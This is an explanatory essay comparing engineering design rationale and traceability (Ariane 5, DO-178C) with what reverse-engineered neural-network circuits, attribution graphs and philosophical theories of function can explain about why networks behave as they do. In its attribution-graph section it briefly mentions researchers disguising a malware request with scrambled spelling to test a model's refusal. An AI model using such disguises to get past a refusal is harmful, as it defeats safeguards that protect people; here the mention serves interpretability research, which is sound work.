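# Mechanism and design rationale in neural networks: what reverse-engineered circuits can say about why a network behaves as it does

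## Design rationale, safety traces and trained networks

A design rationale is a record of why a design is the way it is. Engineers who build aircraft software or railway signalling keep these records so that later readers, such as assessors or new programmers, can find out what a part is for and whether the reasons behind it still hold. Neural networks, the programs behind today's image classifiers and language models, come without such a record. Their behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, and nobody has reasons for the individual values to write down because an automatic procedure adjusts them until the outputs score well.

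Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have meanwhile learned to take parts of trained networks apart and work out what those parts compute. Their work describes mechanism, meaning how the network gets from an input to an output. This description does not replace the missing record, because how a thing works and why someone built it that way are different questions, and developers of safety-critical software have to answer both.

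A design rationale has three elements. The intent is what the designer meant a part to do. The rejected alternatives are the other designs the team considered, each with the reason for dropping it. The assumptions are what must be true of the surroundings for the design to work, such as the range of values a sensor can deliver. Longer definitions also include trade-offs, but a trade-off is usually the reason the team chose one design over another.

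### An unprotected number on Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 40 seconds into its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The European Space Agency and the French space agency CNES set up an independent Inquiry Board. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to the conversion of a single number.

The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measured its attitude and movement and sent the results to the main computer. They had identical hardware and software, with one active and the other on standby, and the software came almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. Its alignment function, which works out before launch how the unit sits relative to gravity and north, computed a quantity called horizontal bias that depends on the horizontal velocity the unit senses. The function converted this value from a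 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. In flight the value exceeded that limit and the conversion raised an error, and the specification required the processor to shut down on any error. The standby unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit put out a diagnostic bit pattern that the main computer treated as flight data, and the computer swung the engine nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that had not happened.

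The developers had known about this kind of danger. They had analysed every operation that could raise an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including horizontal bias, because protection uses processor time and the project had capped the unit's processor workload at 80%. They had also concluded that physics kept these three variables small or that the safety margin was large.

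That decision contains all three elements of a rationale. The intent was to guard the risky conversions while keeping the processor under its workload target. The rejected alternative was to guard all seven. The assumption was that horizontal bias would stay small. This held for Ariane 4, whose horizontal bias cannot reach the limit in the first 40 seconds of its trajectory, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times faster.

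The Board found no reference to a justification for this decision in the source code. Project partners at several contractual levels had agreed on it together, but the volume of documentation had made the reasoning hard to find. The assumption, Lions wrote, "although agreed, was essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". This happened even though the project's documents were good enough that the same report opens by praising their completeness and traceability.

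A clearer note beside the code might not have saved the rocket. The partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so a reviewer who found the assumption could not have checked it against the specification. The Board thought a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault. Still, several of its recommendations concern the reasons behind the code. It told the project to identify every implicit assumption in the flight software and its justification documents, to bring in outside reviewers who would weigh the substance of arguments instead of checking that verifications had been done, and to give justification documents the same attention as code.

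### Traces, and parts that lead nowhere

Safety engineers use traces, which are recorded links between two development artifacts, so that readers don't all have to search the documentation. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) give a very simple example in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*. A project has a requirement, `REQ_123`, and a source code function, `f_1456`, that fulfils it. The trace is the comment `[REQ_123]` on the line above the function, which an engineer adds by hand after looking at both the requirement and the function. The comment contains no argument that the function fulfils the requirement, but writing it makes the engineer think about what the function is for, and it gives an assessor a place to start asking questions.

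A project has traceability when such links connect every requirement to whatever implements it, and every part back to a requirement or a recorded design decision. DO-178C sets this out for civil aviation software. Holloway (2015) notes in *Explicate ‘78* that compliance with the previous edition, DO-178B, had been the primary route to regulatory approval for software on commercial aircraft for about two decades. DO-178C came out in December 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013.

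DO-178C distinguishes high-level from low-level requirements. High-level requirements express the software's intended behaviour at its boundaries with the rest of the system, according to Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. They need not reflect the program's internal organisation. Low-level requirements do reflect it, and the standard defines them as "software requirements from which Source Code can be directly implemented without further information". Engineers must make architectural decisions to get from one level to the other, because they can assign detailed requirements only after dividing the software into components.

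Suppose, for example, that a high-level requirement is to warn the crew when cabin altitude passes 10,000 feet. A programmer cannot write the code from that alone. The low-level requirements might be to read the pressure sensor ten times a second and to switch the warning on after five readings in a row beyond the limit. The function that implements them has a comment referring to them, and they in turn refer to the high-level requirement. But the high-level requirement does not mention five readings in a row. An engineer added that condition so that a noisy sensor would not set off false alarms.

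Aviation engineers call an addition like this a derived requirement, and DO-178C has a procedure for it. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide that the US aviation regulator wrote for its own engineers, developers should state the reason for each derived high-level requirement when they define it. They should also pass all derived requirements, high-level and low-level, to the people who assess the whole system's safety. A programmer may not know whether an extra half-second of delay is harmless, as it may be in a cabin-pressure warning, or dangerous, as it may be in a stall warning. The stated reason is a piece of design rationale, recorded where the chain of links would otherwise break.

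A part that traces to no requirement and has no stated reason is therefore a warning sign. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that when engineers cannot trace a piece of code, they may discover that the project does not need it or, worse, that it introduces unwanted functionality. NASA gives the same reason for tracing code and tests back to requirements, that no functionality should get into the system without a justification. If no code traces to a requirement, someone has usually forgotten to implement it.

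Ariane 5 shows the limit of the method. The alignment function served no purpose after lift-off, yet it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement written more than ten years before for earlier Ariane models. If a countdown stopped in its last seconds, the function let the launch team restart without repeating the normal alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. Launch teams had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepares for launch in a different sequence and did not need it, but the project kept the requirement so that the rocket would share software with its predecessor. An engineer who traced the function upwards would have found a real requirement, and the check would have passed. To see that the requirement no longer applied, the engineer would have had to know the reason for it.

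### Writing the reasons down afterwards

Engineers mostly do not have the reasons for a design ready before they build. *A Rational Design Process*, a 1986 paper by the software engineers Parnas and Clements, argued that no project ever derives its design step by step from a statement of requirements. Customers do not know exactly what they want. Many details come to light only during implementation, and some of them undo earlier decisions. Designers bring along favourite ideas, and for economic reasons they reuse software from other projects that is good enough without being ideal. The alignment function in Ariane 5, which first flew ten years later, fits that description.

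They advised the team to fake the ideal process by writing the documents it would have produced and revising them whenever the design changes, so that each change reads as if it had been planned from the start. They compared this with mathematics, where a first proof often comes from a tortured search but the published proof is a later, simpler one. Readers want to know that the theorem is true and have little interest in how it was discovered. Someone who maintains a program likewise needs to understand it more than to know its history.

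They depart from the ideal on one point, recording every design alternative they considered and rejected, with the reasons for considering and dropping it. A maintainer who asks years later why the program does not do the obvious thing should find the answer there.

So an account of reasons can be honest and useful even when its author writes it late and tidies up the order of events. Safety practice allows this too. According to Aravantinos and Diehl, DO-178C does not dictate the order in which a project develops its artifacts. A team could in principle add all its traces at the end if it can justify that the final state is coherent, though Aravantinos and Diehl do not recommend this.

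The late account is trustworthy because the author of the faked document took part in the design. They know what they were trying to achieve, which options they tried, and at least some of what they took for granted. An outside analyst has only the product. Someone reading the Ariane code with no access to the project would see four guarded conversions and three unguarded ones, and could work out exactly which input would cause a shutdown. They could not tell whether the three were left unguarded because of an oversight, a processor budget or an argument about physical limits, since the code would be the same in each case. The Board knew of the 80% target because someone told it. It could report that the old alignment requirement was kept for commonality, but it had to write "presumably" when explaining why commonality was wanted.

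Rejected alternatives are the hardest element of a design rationale for an outsider to recover, because an option nobody adopted usually leaves no mark on what was built. Assumptions are hard for insiders to recover too. Parnas and Clements warn that people who document a project near its end have lived with it so long that they take the major decisions for granted and write down small details instead. Insiders know more than outsiders, but not everything, and they tend to miss whatever seemed too obvious to mention.

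### How training sets the weights

A trained network also has no insider, at least for its internal workings. A network is made of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The weights are adjustable numbers, and a large language model has billions of them. The intermediate results for a particular input are the network's activations.

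Engineers collect the data and choose the architecture and the training objective. For a pedestrian detector, the data are street photographs with a box drawn around each pedestrian. The architecture is the number, kind and arrangement of the layers. The training objective is the quantity that training optimises, usually a loss, which measures how far the network's answer is from the right one. For a language model, the data are text, and the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Developers of chat assistants then typically add reinforcement learning, in which people or other programs score the model's outputs and training increases that score, called the reward signal.

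Training itself is repetition. The weights start out at random values. The training program runs some examples through the network, computes the loss, and works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that loss. Then it moves each weight a little way in the direction that helps:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $L$ the loss, and $\eta$ a small number that sets the step size. Take a toy network with a single weight, which multiplies its input by $w$. Let the input be 2, the target output 6 and the starting weight 1. The network outputs 2, and the squared error is 16. The slope of the loss is −16, so with $\eta = 0.05$ the weight moves from 1 to 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 and the error drops to 5.76. Training a large network repeats this step many times, updating all the weights at once.

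In the toy case, the weight is now 1.8 because that value gives a smaller error than 1 did. The same explanation applies to every weight in every trained network, which makes it uninformative. Even a complete log of every update to every weight would contain nothing like "this part is here to detect wheels", because no step in training involves a purpose for a part. Training uses a single error value for the whole network and spreads credit or blame for it over all the weights.

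People choose the photographs, the number of layers and the loss, often by trying several versions and keeping whichever scored best. Those choices may have a written rationale as good as any other engineer's, but it does not cover the inside of the network, and Aravantinos and Diehl argue that it could hardly do so. If engineers could break "recognise pedestrians" down into low-level requirements, they could write code for each one by hand and would not need a network. People use networks for exactly those functions that nobody has managed to break down that way. A safety conference rejected Aravantinos and Diehl's paper in 2019, and the harshest reviewer called it immature, but that complaint was mainly about their sketchy proposals for new kinds of trace. The argument about low-level requirements does not depend on those proposals.

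They also wrote that nobody could interpret the role of any one neuron, a single unit within a layer. Work on features and circuits has since made that judgement outdated. A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that a network represents in its activations, either in one unit or across many. In a network that sorts photographs, one pattern of activity might appear when the picture contains a wheel and another when it contains a car window. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. If the wheel and window features feed, through strong positive weights, into a third feature that responds to cars, the units involved and the connections between them form a circuit for recognising cars. Researchers test a proposed circuit largely by ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's activity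 and seeing what changes in the output.

Like a low-level requirement, a circuit description of this kind identifies a component, its inputs and what it computes. But engineers write a low-level requirement before or alongside the code and can say where it came from, while an analyst reads a circuit off the finished network, like the outsider with the Ariane listing. Ariane's project partners could explain the 80% target, but a trained network has nobody in that role. Even the word "for", in "a circuit for recognising cars", needs care, because no designer meant the circuit to do anything and philosophers have more than one account of what a part's function is.

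Someone analyzing a network has some information that the reader of the Ariane code lacked. The training objective is an explicit formula. The training data are available, at least to the developer, and so may be checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. Which parts of a design rationale (the intent, the rejected alternatives or the assumptions) can an analyst supply after training? Would they come from the network's circuits, its training objective or its training data?

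## What a reverse-engineered circuit establishes

The strongest case for circuits comes from a very small network that researchers have reverse-engineered almost completely. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two numbers modulo a prime p, which means the count restarts at 0 when it reaches p. With p = 7, for example, 3 + 5 gives 1.

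The real network works with p = 113. It is a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, but with only one layer. That layer has four attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, and 512 neurons, which then process it. The network reads the two numbers, scores each of the 113 possible answers, and outputs the one with the highest score.

### Addition by rotation

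The network adds two numbers modulo 113 by treating them as angles, whereas a programmer would add them and subtract 113 if the result was 113 or more. For each number a, the network looks up cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus, and k is a whole number called the frequency. With p = 7 and k = 1, the seven numbers are evenly spaced around a circle, with 3 at (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 at (−0.22, −0.97).

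The attention heads and neurons then combine the two points with identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

For 3 and 5 the results are 0.62 and 0.78, the coordinates of the number 1. The angle for 8 is one full turn past the angle for 1, so the wrap-around of modular addition needs no extra step.

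Finally the network scores every candidate answer c:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) never change for a given candidate, so the network can hold them as weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. With k = 1, candidate 1 scores 1, but its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.62, which is uncomfortably close. The network widens the gap by adding up the scores from several frequencies. In the example with p = 7, three are enough to flatten every rival:

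| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

For p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, and the network uses five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Frequency 14 alone would hardly separate the right answer, which scores 1, from the one eight places away, which scores 0.998. Frequency 35 scores −0.990 there, so the two sum to nearly zero. Sixteen places away both frequencies score high, but frequency 52 lowers the total.

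### Evidence that the network does this

An algorithm that gives the right answers is not necessarily the one the network runs, so Nanda and colleagues looked for traces of it in the weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the table in which the network looks up its inputs. Only six of the 56 frequencies were noticeably present, and the rest of the network made significant use of five. The weights leading from the neurons to the scores matched the cosines and sines of those five frequencies, with an error below 0.55% of the weights' overall size. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula containing a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity.

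These patterns could still be by-products of some other computation, so the researchers also ran ablations and measured the loss. For comparison, a network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of about 4.7.

| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
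| Keep only the neuron activity that the circuit uses | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the neuron activity that the circuit uses | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss sharply, while removing any of the others did no harm.

Two of the interventions improved the network, which contains leftover activity outside the circuit that slightly hurts its answers. The circuit therefore describes the network without that activity. The five cosines account for 95% of the variation in the scores. The abstract's claim to "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm is a little strong, though the task has only 12,769 possible inputs and researchers can check every one.

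The circuit also explains an oddity in the network's training. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the pairs, and it soon got all of these right while failing on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs shot up to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's scores at each stage of training. This should do little damage while the network is merely memorising, because memorised answers are spread over all the frequencies. From about pass 1,400 onwards it did more and more damage, so the circuit had been growing for some 8,000 passes before accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped. The jump came when weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers.

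This measurement requires knowing the final circuit, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not use it to predict when a jump will come. It is still a good test of the account, because the five frequencies would be unlikely to emerge so steadily during training if they were an artefact of how the researchers analysed the finished network.

Four more networks of the same design, started from other random weights, learned the same algorithm. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) also found it in a different type of network, again by intervening on the weights. The fit is worse for networks trained with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training. With 20% of neurons switched off, the cosines accounted for only 71% to 74% of the variation in the scores, although those networks were also worse at the task.

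### What the account supports

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it better. The modular-addition circuit does very well by this standard.

A reverse-engineered circuit lets us predict the effects of interventions nobody has tried. In the example with p = 7, if the network kept only frequency 2, the closest rivals to 1 would be 4 and 5 instead of 0 and 2, as the table shows. If the large network kept only frequency 14, the closest rivals to the correct answer should be the answers eight places away from it.

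The same reasoning works backwards, from an error to its source. If a damaged copy of the network started giving answers that were eight places off, an engineer would suspect the frequencies that normally distinguish those answers from the correct ones, starting with 35, and would know which neurons to inspect. Testing from the outside could reveal the errors and their pattern, but would not identify the neurons to inspect.

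The account also describes what each part contributes. Nanda and colleagues assigned 44 neurons to frequency 14. Two of the four attention heads multiply the cosines and sines that the identities require, and the other two only amplify the signals.

Two of the network's attention heads, half the total, amplify signals. The authors speculate that the network may have learned to do this to compensate for weight decay, which pushes the numbers in the input table to be small. They are right to call this speculation, because they intervened on the finished network, and those interventions could only show what the heads do there.

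Some philosophers would say that the distinction between how and why is overdrawn. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies a tradition from the philosophy of science, summed up as "explaining why by explaining how", to neural networks. In this tradition, you explain why something happens by finding the parts that produce it and showing how they work together. This seems right for a question such as "why did the network answer 1 when given 3 and 5?", because the circuit leaves nothing more to ask about that output.

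A design rationale explains why a network has the circuit it does, for example why it adds by rotation when a table of all 12,769 answers would be just as correct. That explanation has to come from outside the circuit. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports two relevant findings from follow-up work: a proof that this solution maximises the margin, which is the gap between the score for the right answer and the best wrong score, and experiments in which other training settings led to other circuits. Nobody had explained why the network uses frequency 14, or why one of its four sister networks used 2, 9, 19 and 31 and another used 40, 44 and 53.

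The circuit also leaves open what the network is for and when someone may rely on it. Suppose a user needs addition modulo 109 and installs this network by mistake. Its answers are correct when the sum is below 109 and wrong otherwise. An analyst who knows the circuit could list the failures in advance, but only after learning that the user wanted 109, because the weights are the same whichever modulus the user wanted. The Ariane 5 failure was similar in that the software did what it had always done, but its surroundings had changed.

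### Tracing circuits in language models

Researchers cannot go through a language model neuron by neuron, because nobody can list all its inputs and its individual neurons typically respond to several unrelated things. The most developed substitute is the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps by which a model got from one particular prompt to its next word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, sets out the method.

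They first train a stand-in for the model's neurons. It consists of millions of features, of which only a hundred or so are active on any one word, and it learns to reproduce what the layers of neurons put out. Researchers can usually work out what a feature responds to by looking at the texts that activate it. For a given prompt, they then add "error nodes", which make up the difference between the stand-in and the real model, and they freeze the attention heads, which means that they take as given which earlier words each head draws on. With those parts fixed, the influence of one feature on another becomes simple multiplication:

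$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source feature's activation, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target. The input to any feature is the sum of the values on the arrows that lead into it. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program prunes it to the most influential parts. This keeps about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. People then label the features and group similar ones by hand.

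Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time. They gave it the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it continued with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" promoted the word "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and switched on the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

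Haiku's method for ordinary addition resembles the small network's in that several partial answers reinforce each other at the correct one. For 36 + 59, one group of features works out that the last digit is 5 and another that the sum is near 92. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph showed the separate pathways correctly but could not be used to predict the exact output.

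### How much the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also say that their published examples are successes, and that even these cover only a small fraction of what goes on in the model. The estimate of a quarter is informal and comes from the people who built the tool, who had no fixed criterion for "satisfying", but it is more useful than a selection of good examples without a success rate.

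When the stand-in runs on its own, with no error nodes to correct it, its most likely next word matches that of the 18-layer test model on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose fairly hard prompts, leaving out those on which the model was at least 80% confident.

Two other scores apply to the graphs themselves. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt. The rest traces back to error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The completeness score is more lenient because it gives partial credit for steps whose inputs are mostly known. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four ways of building the stand-in on the same 100 prompts, and the best reached 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness. So even with a recent design, more than a third of the influence on an average output traces back to error nodes.

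Both scores leave out why the attention heads attend where they do, so even 0.902 does not mean that the graphs explain 90% of the computation. Sometimes the omitted part is what most needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with the correct option marked B. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because of a feature that was active on the correct option. The graph does not show how the model knew which option was correct, because that happened in the attention heads. In another case, they disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from, which an engineer accounting for a safety behaviour would want to know.

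A complete graph can still be wrong about the mechanism, because the stand-in was trained to match the model's numbers and may compute them differently. The researchers checked this by suppressing features in the real model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean that both ranked the effects identically. When they disturbed the stand-in and the real model in the same way, the results pointed in similar directions one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably from layer to layer. Lindsey and colleagues also point out that the way the interventions work makes some of the agreement trivial, and they put the most trust in changes to the model's actual output.

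Other groups have since taken up the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public version for models with publicly available weights. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended it to a model that also takes images, where human experts again assembled the final circuit from the graph. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that it is still unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that matter most for safety.

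For traceability, the biggest difference from the small network may be scope. A requirement applies to every input, and so does the circuit that Nanda and colleagues described, but an attribution graph covers only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to identify connections that hold across all prompts, but found them mostly hard to understand outside narrow areas such as two-digit addition.

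Feature labels are another weak point. In the addition study, the researchers could plot a feature's activity on all 10,000 problems, and they found that they had mislabelled several features by relying on example texts alone. One feature they had labelled "the sum ends in 5" responded only when a number ending in 6 was added to a number ending in 9. Features that concern refusals have no complete set of problems to plot, so a wrong label is much harder to catch.

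## Three senses in which a part of a network has a function

Nanda and colleagues could say what the amplifying heads in their modular-addition network do, but they could only guess why the network has them. The question "what is this part for?" doesn't distinguish what a part does from why it is there. Philosophers have debated the question for decades, mostly about organs such as hearts and kidneys, and three of their answers are useful for neural networks. A part's causal-role function is what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole. Its selected function is the effect that explains why it arose or survived. Its intended function is what a designer meant it to do.

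In most machines the three senses coincide, so engineers seldom need to separate them. A bilge pump moves water out of a ship, the shipyard fitted it for that reason, and its designer intended it to do that. In a trained network, a part's function can differ from one sense to another.

### What a part contributes

In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) thought that naming a part's function explains how the system around the part does what it does. Until the 1970s, almost every philosopher who wrote about functions assumed that it explains why the part is there. On Cummins's account, each worker on an assembly line can do many things, and a worker's function is whichever of them we cite when we explain how the line makes its product. If the line makes two products, the same worker may have a function in making only one of them.

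For Cummins, a part has a function only relative to an explanation of something the whole system can do. The function must be something the part can do, and the explanation must be good and rely on it. The heart both pumps and thumps, but pumping is its function because the usual account of how blood carries food and oxygen relies on it. If a psychologist found that the regular thump helped to produce some mental disposition, thumping would also be a function, relative to an explanation of that disposition.

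This risks making every effect a function of something. Cummins replied that an analysis is worth more when the parts do simpler things than the whole, and things of a different kind, so that the way they are organised explains what the whole does. He conceded that this is a matter of degree. The modular-addition circuit does well on his test, because multiplying cosines is very different from adding whole numbers on a circle.

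Circuit research fits Cummins's account of functional analysis almost exactly, and ablation is a way of checking the roles it assigns. As in his account, the list of functions therefore depends on how the analyst divides up the system. For example, researchers who train a larger stand-in for a language model's neurons often find that one feature has split into several. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that this is a problem only for someone who expects a single correct division. They would judge a division by how well it supports prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

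The other feature, which matters more for safety, is that a causal role sets no standard that a part could fail to meet. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, gives the example of clouds, which have the role of producing rain in the water cycle, though a cloud that produces none has not malfunctioned. She also describes a washing machine, which an analyst could study for its capacity to clean clothes, rattle the dishes in the cupboard or warm the room. Inspecting the machine does not settle which capacity to explain, or what floor and voltage to assume. Similarly, when a user wants sums modulo 109 from the network that adds modulo 113, the causal roles of its parts do not determine whether it is malfunctioning.

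### Why a part is there

Larry Wright's 1973 article "Functions" defended the older idea in a new form. On Wright's account, a part's function is, roughly, the effect that explains why the part is there. The heart is there because it pumps blood, not because it thumps. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits the article with reorienting the debate and describes much of the later literature as a refinement of it. Cummins objected that if there is a sense of "because" in which the heart is there because it pumps, that sense needs explaining as much as "function" does.

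Millikan defines a part's function by its history. Her "proper functions", the best-known version of selected functions, belong to items copied from earlier ones whose effects helped the lineage continue. Any self-sustaining cycle would meet that condition, so she also requires that the trait won out over actual competitors that lacked it. A deaf ear still has the function of hearing, because ears exist today thanks to ancestors' ears that worked. Selected functions therefore provide a sense in which a part can fail, which causal roles lack.

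Cummins argued against appealing to this kind of history. Some single-celled organisms have a contractile vacuole, a small pump that expels excess water. Marine species have it too, although their problem in seawater is losing water. He concluded that the process that puts the pump into an organism does not depend on what the pump does, because mutation alters the genetic plan and natural selection only removes some of the plans. Millikan replies that a trait that helped an ancestor survive is one of the causes of its descendants' existence, and so of the trait's presence in them. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* agrees with Cummins about the main purpose of functional analysis, but argues that he goes too far in dismissing a part's history altogether. Millikan's reply seems right, since Cummins's point about mutation shows only that selection is one cause among several.

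### What someone meant a part to do

Cummins allowed that a function can explain why something is there when someone put it there to perform that function. If someone asks why a sundial has an upright, we can answer that its shadow indicates the time. Cummins wrote that this is a real explanation because it gives the reason of the person who put the upright there. The explanation depends on the designer's belief that the upright will work. A device meant to prevent accidents still has that intended function even if it cannot prevent any.

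He then changes the story so that the stone fell from a ruined building and stuck in a mosaic, and local people have used its shadow to tell the time for centuries. Telling the time is now the stone's function because people regularly use it that way, but this function doesn't explain why the stone is there, because nobody put it there.

Philosophers of technology have built on the link between function and use. In *Produced to Use*, Houkes and Vermaas (2009) argue that an account of what an artifact is cannot start from functions. They start from the use plan, roughly the series of actions people take to reach a goal with the object. *Engineering, science and biology*, a chapter on the same approach, separates functions relative to a use plan from roles that people assign by physical or chemical analysis without any plan, and treats the first as central to technology. Ariane 5's alignment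 software illustrates the distinction. Its use plan was to restart a countdown quickly, but no Ariane 5 launch team was ever going to carry that out. An analysis of the code alone would have given the software the same role on Ariane 4 and Ariane 5.

### Marr's levels and explanation by purpose

The neuroscientist David Marr gave interpretability researchers another vocabulary for these questions. In 1982 he distinguished three levels at which one can study a machine that processes information. The implementation level concerns the physical machinery. The algorithmic level concerns the steps the machine follows and how it encodes its inputs and outputs. The computational level concerns what the machine computes, for what goal, and why that computation suits the goal.

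In the modular-addition network, matrix multiplication is the implementation and addition by rotation is the algorithm. At the computational level, the network adds modulo 113, but a full account at that level also explains why this is the right thing to compute. Suppose a similar network that adds modulo 12 were part of a clock. Eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock, so adding modulo 12 is right because of how people number the hours. An analyst who had only the weights could not discover that reason.

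Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use Marr's levels and place explanations by purpose outside the field. They define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations of the network itself that refer to entities really present in it, trace a continuous chain of causes from input to output, and could turn out false. They contrast these causal explanations with other kinds, including telic explanations, which account for something by its purpose, as when we say that the heart is for pumping blood. They don't consider the other kinds useless.

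This is in some tension with their claim that talk of a network's computations covers Marr's computational level, which includes goals. The tension eases if that level has two parts. A researcher can work out from the mechanism what a network computes, but why that computation is appropriate depends on the network's surroundings. Their measure of a good explanation concerns the first part. They define an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's layer by layer, so it could be perfectly faithful without mentioning a purpose.

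### Whether gradient descent gives parts a selected function

Explaining organs by their purpose became respectable because natural selection gave those explanations a causal history. Training may do the same for circuits. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that it does, that training is a form of artificial selection, and that the function of a configuration of weights is its role in minimising the loss.

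The case is strongest where training includes weight decay, the penalty on large weights. In its simplest form the update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} + \lambda w\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. A weight stops moving when $-\partial L/\partial w = \lambda w$, that is, when the pull from the loss exactly balances the decay. Take the toy network from earlier, which multiplies its input of 2 by $w$ and should output 6. With $\lambda = 1$ the weight settles at about 2.67 instead of 3. If the training examples then changed so that the weight made no difference to the loss, each step with $\eta = 0.05$ would shrink it by 5%, and after 100 steps less than 1% would be left. A sizeable weight that survives long training of this kind is there because of something it does for the loss, which is very close to Wright's formula.

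Cummins's objection also has less force for networks trained by gradient descent. He held that the process that puts a structure into an organism is insensitive to what the structure does. In gradient descent, the size and direction of each weight change depend on its effect on the loss, so the only counterparts to blind mutation are the random starting weights and the random order of the examples.

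Millikan's second condition, that a trait must have won out over actual competitors, counts against this. Gradient descent works on a single network. It calculates how the loss would change if a weight were slightly different, but the network with the different weight never exists, so it isn't an actual competitor. Developers often train several networks and keep the best, and those networks do compete, but the developers are choosing between whole networks, not between particular parts.

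Someone who wants to keep selected functions could use another of Millikan's ideas, from *In Defense of Proper Functions*, that a thing can derive its function from the device that produced it, even if it is too malformed to perform that function. People built the training program to produce networks with a low loss, so perhaps every part of a network inherits the function of lowering the loss. This avoids the problem of the missing population, but it gives all parts the same function. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) makes the related point that we can't infer a model's functional capacities from its learning objective.

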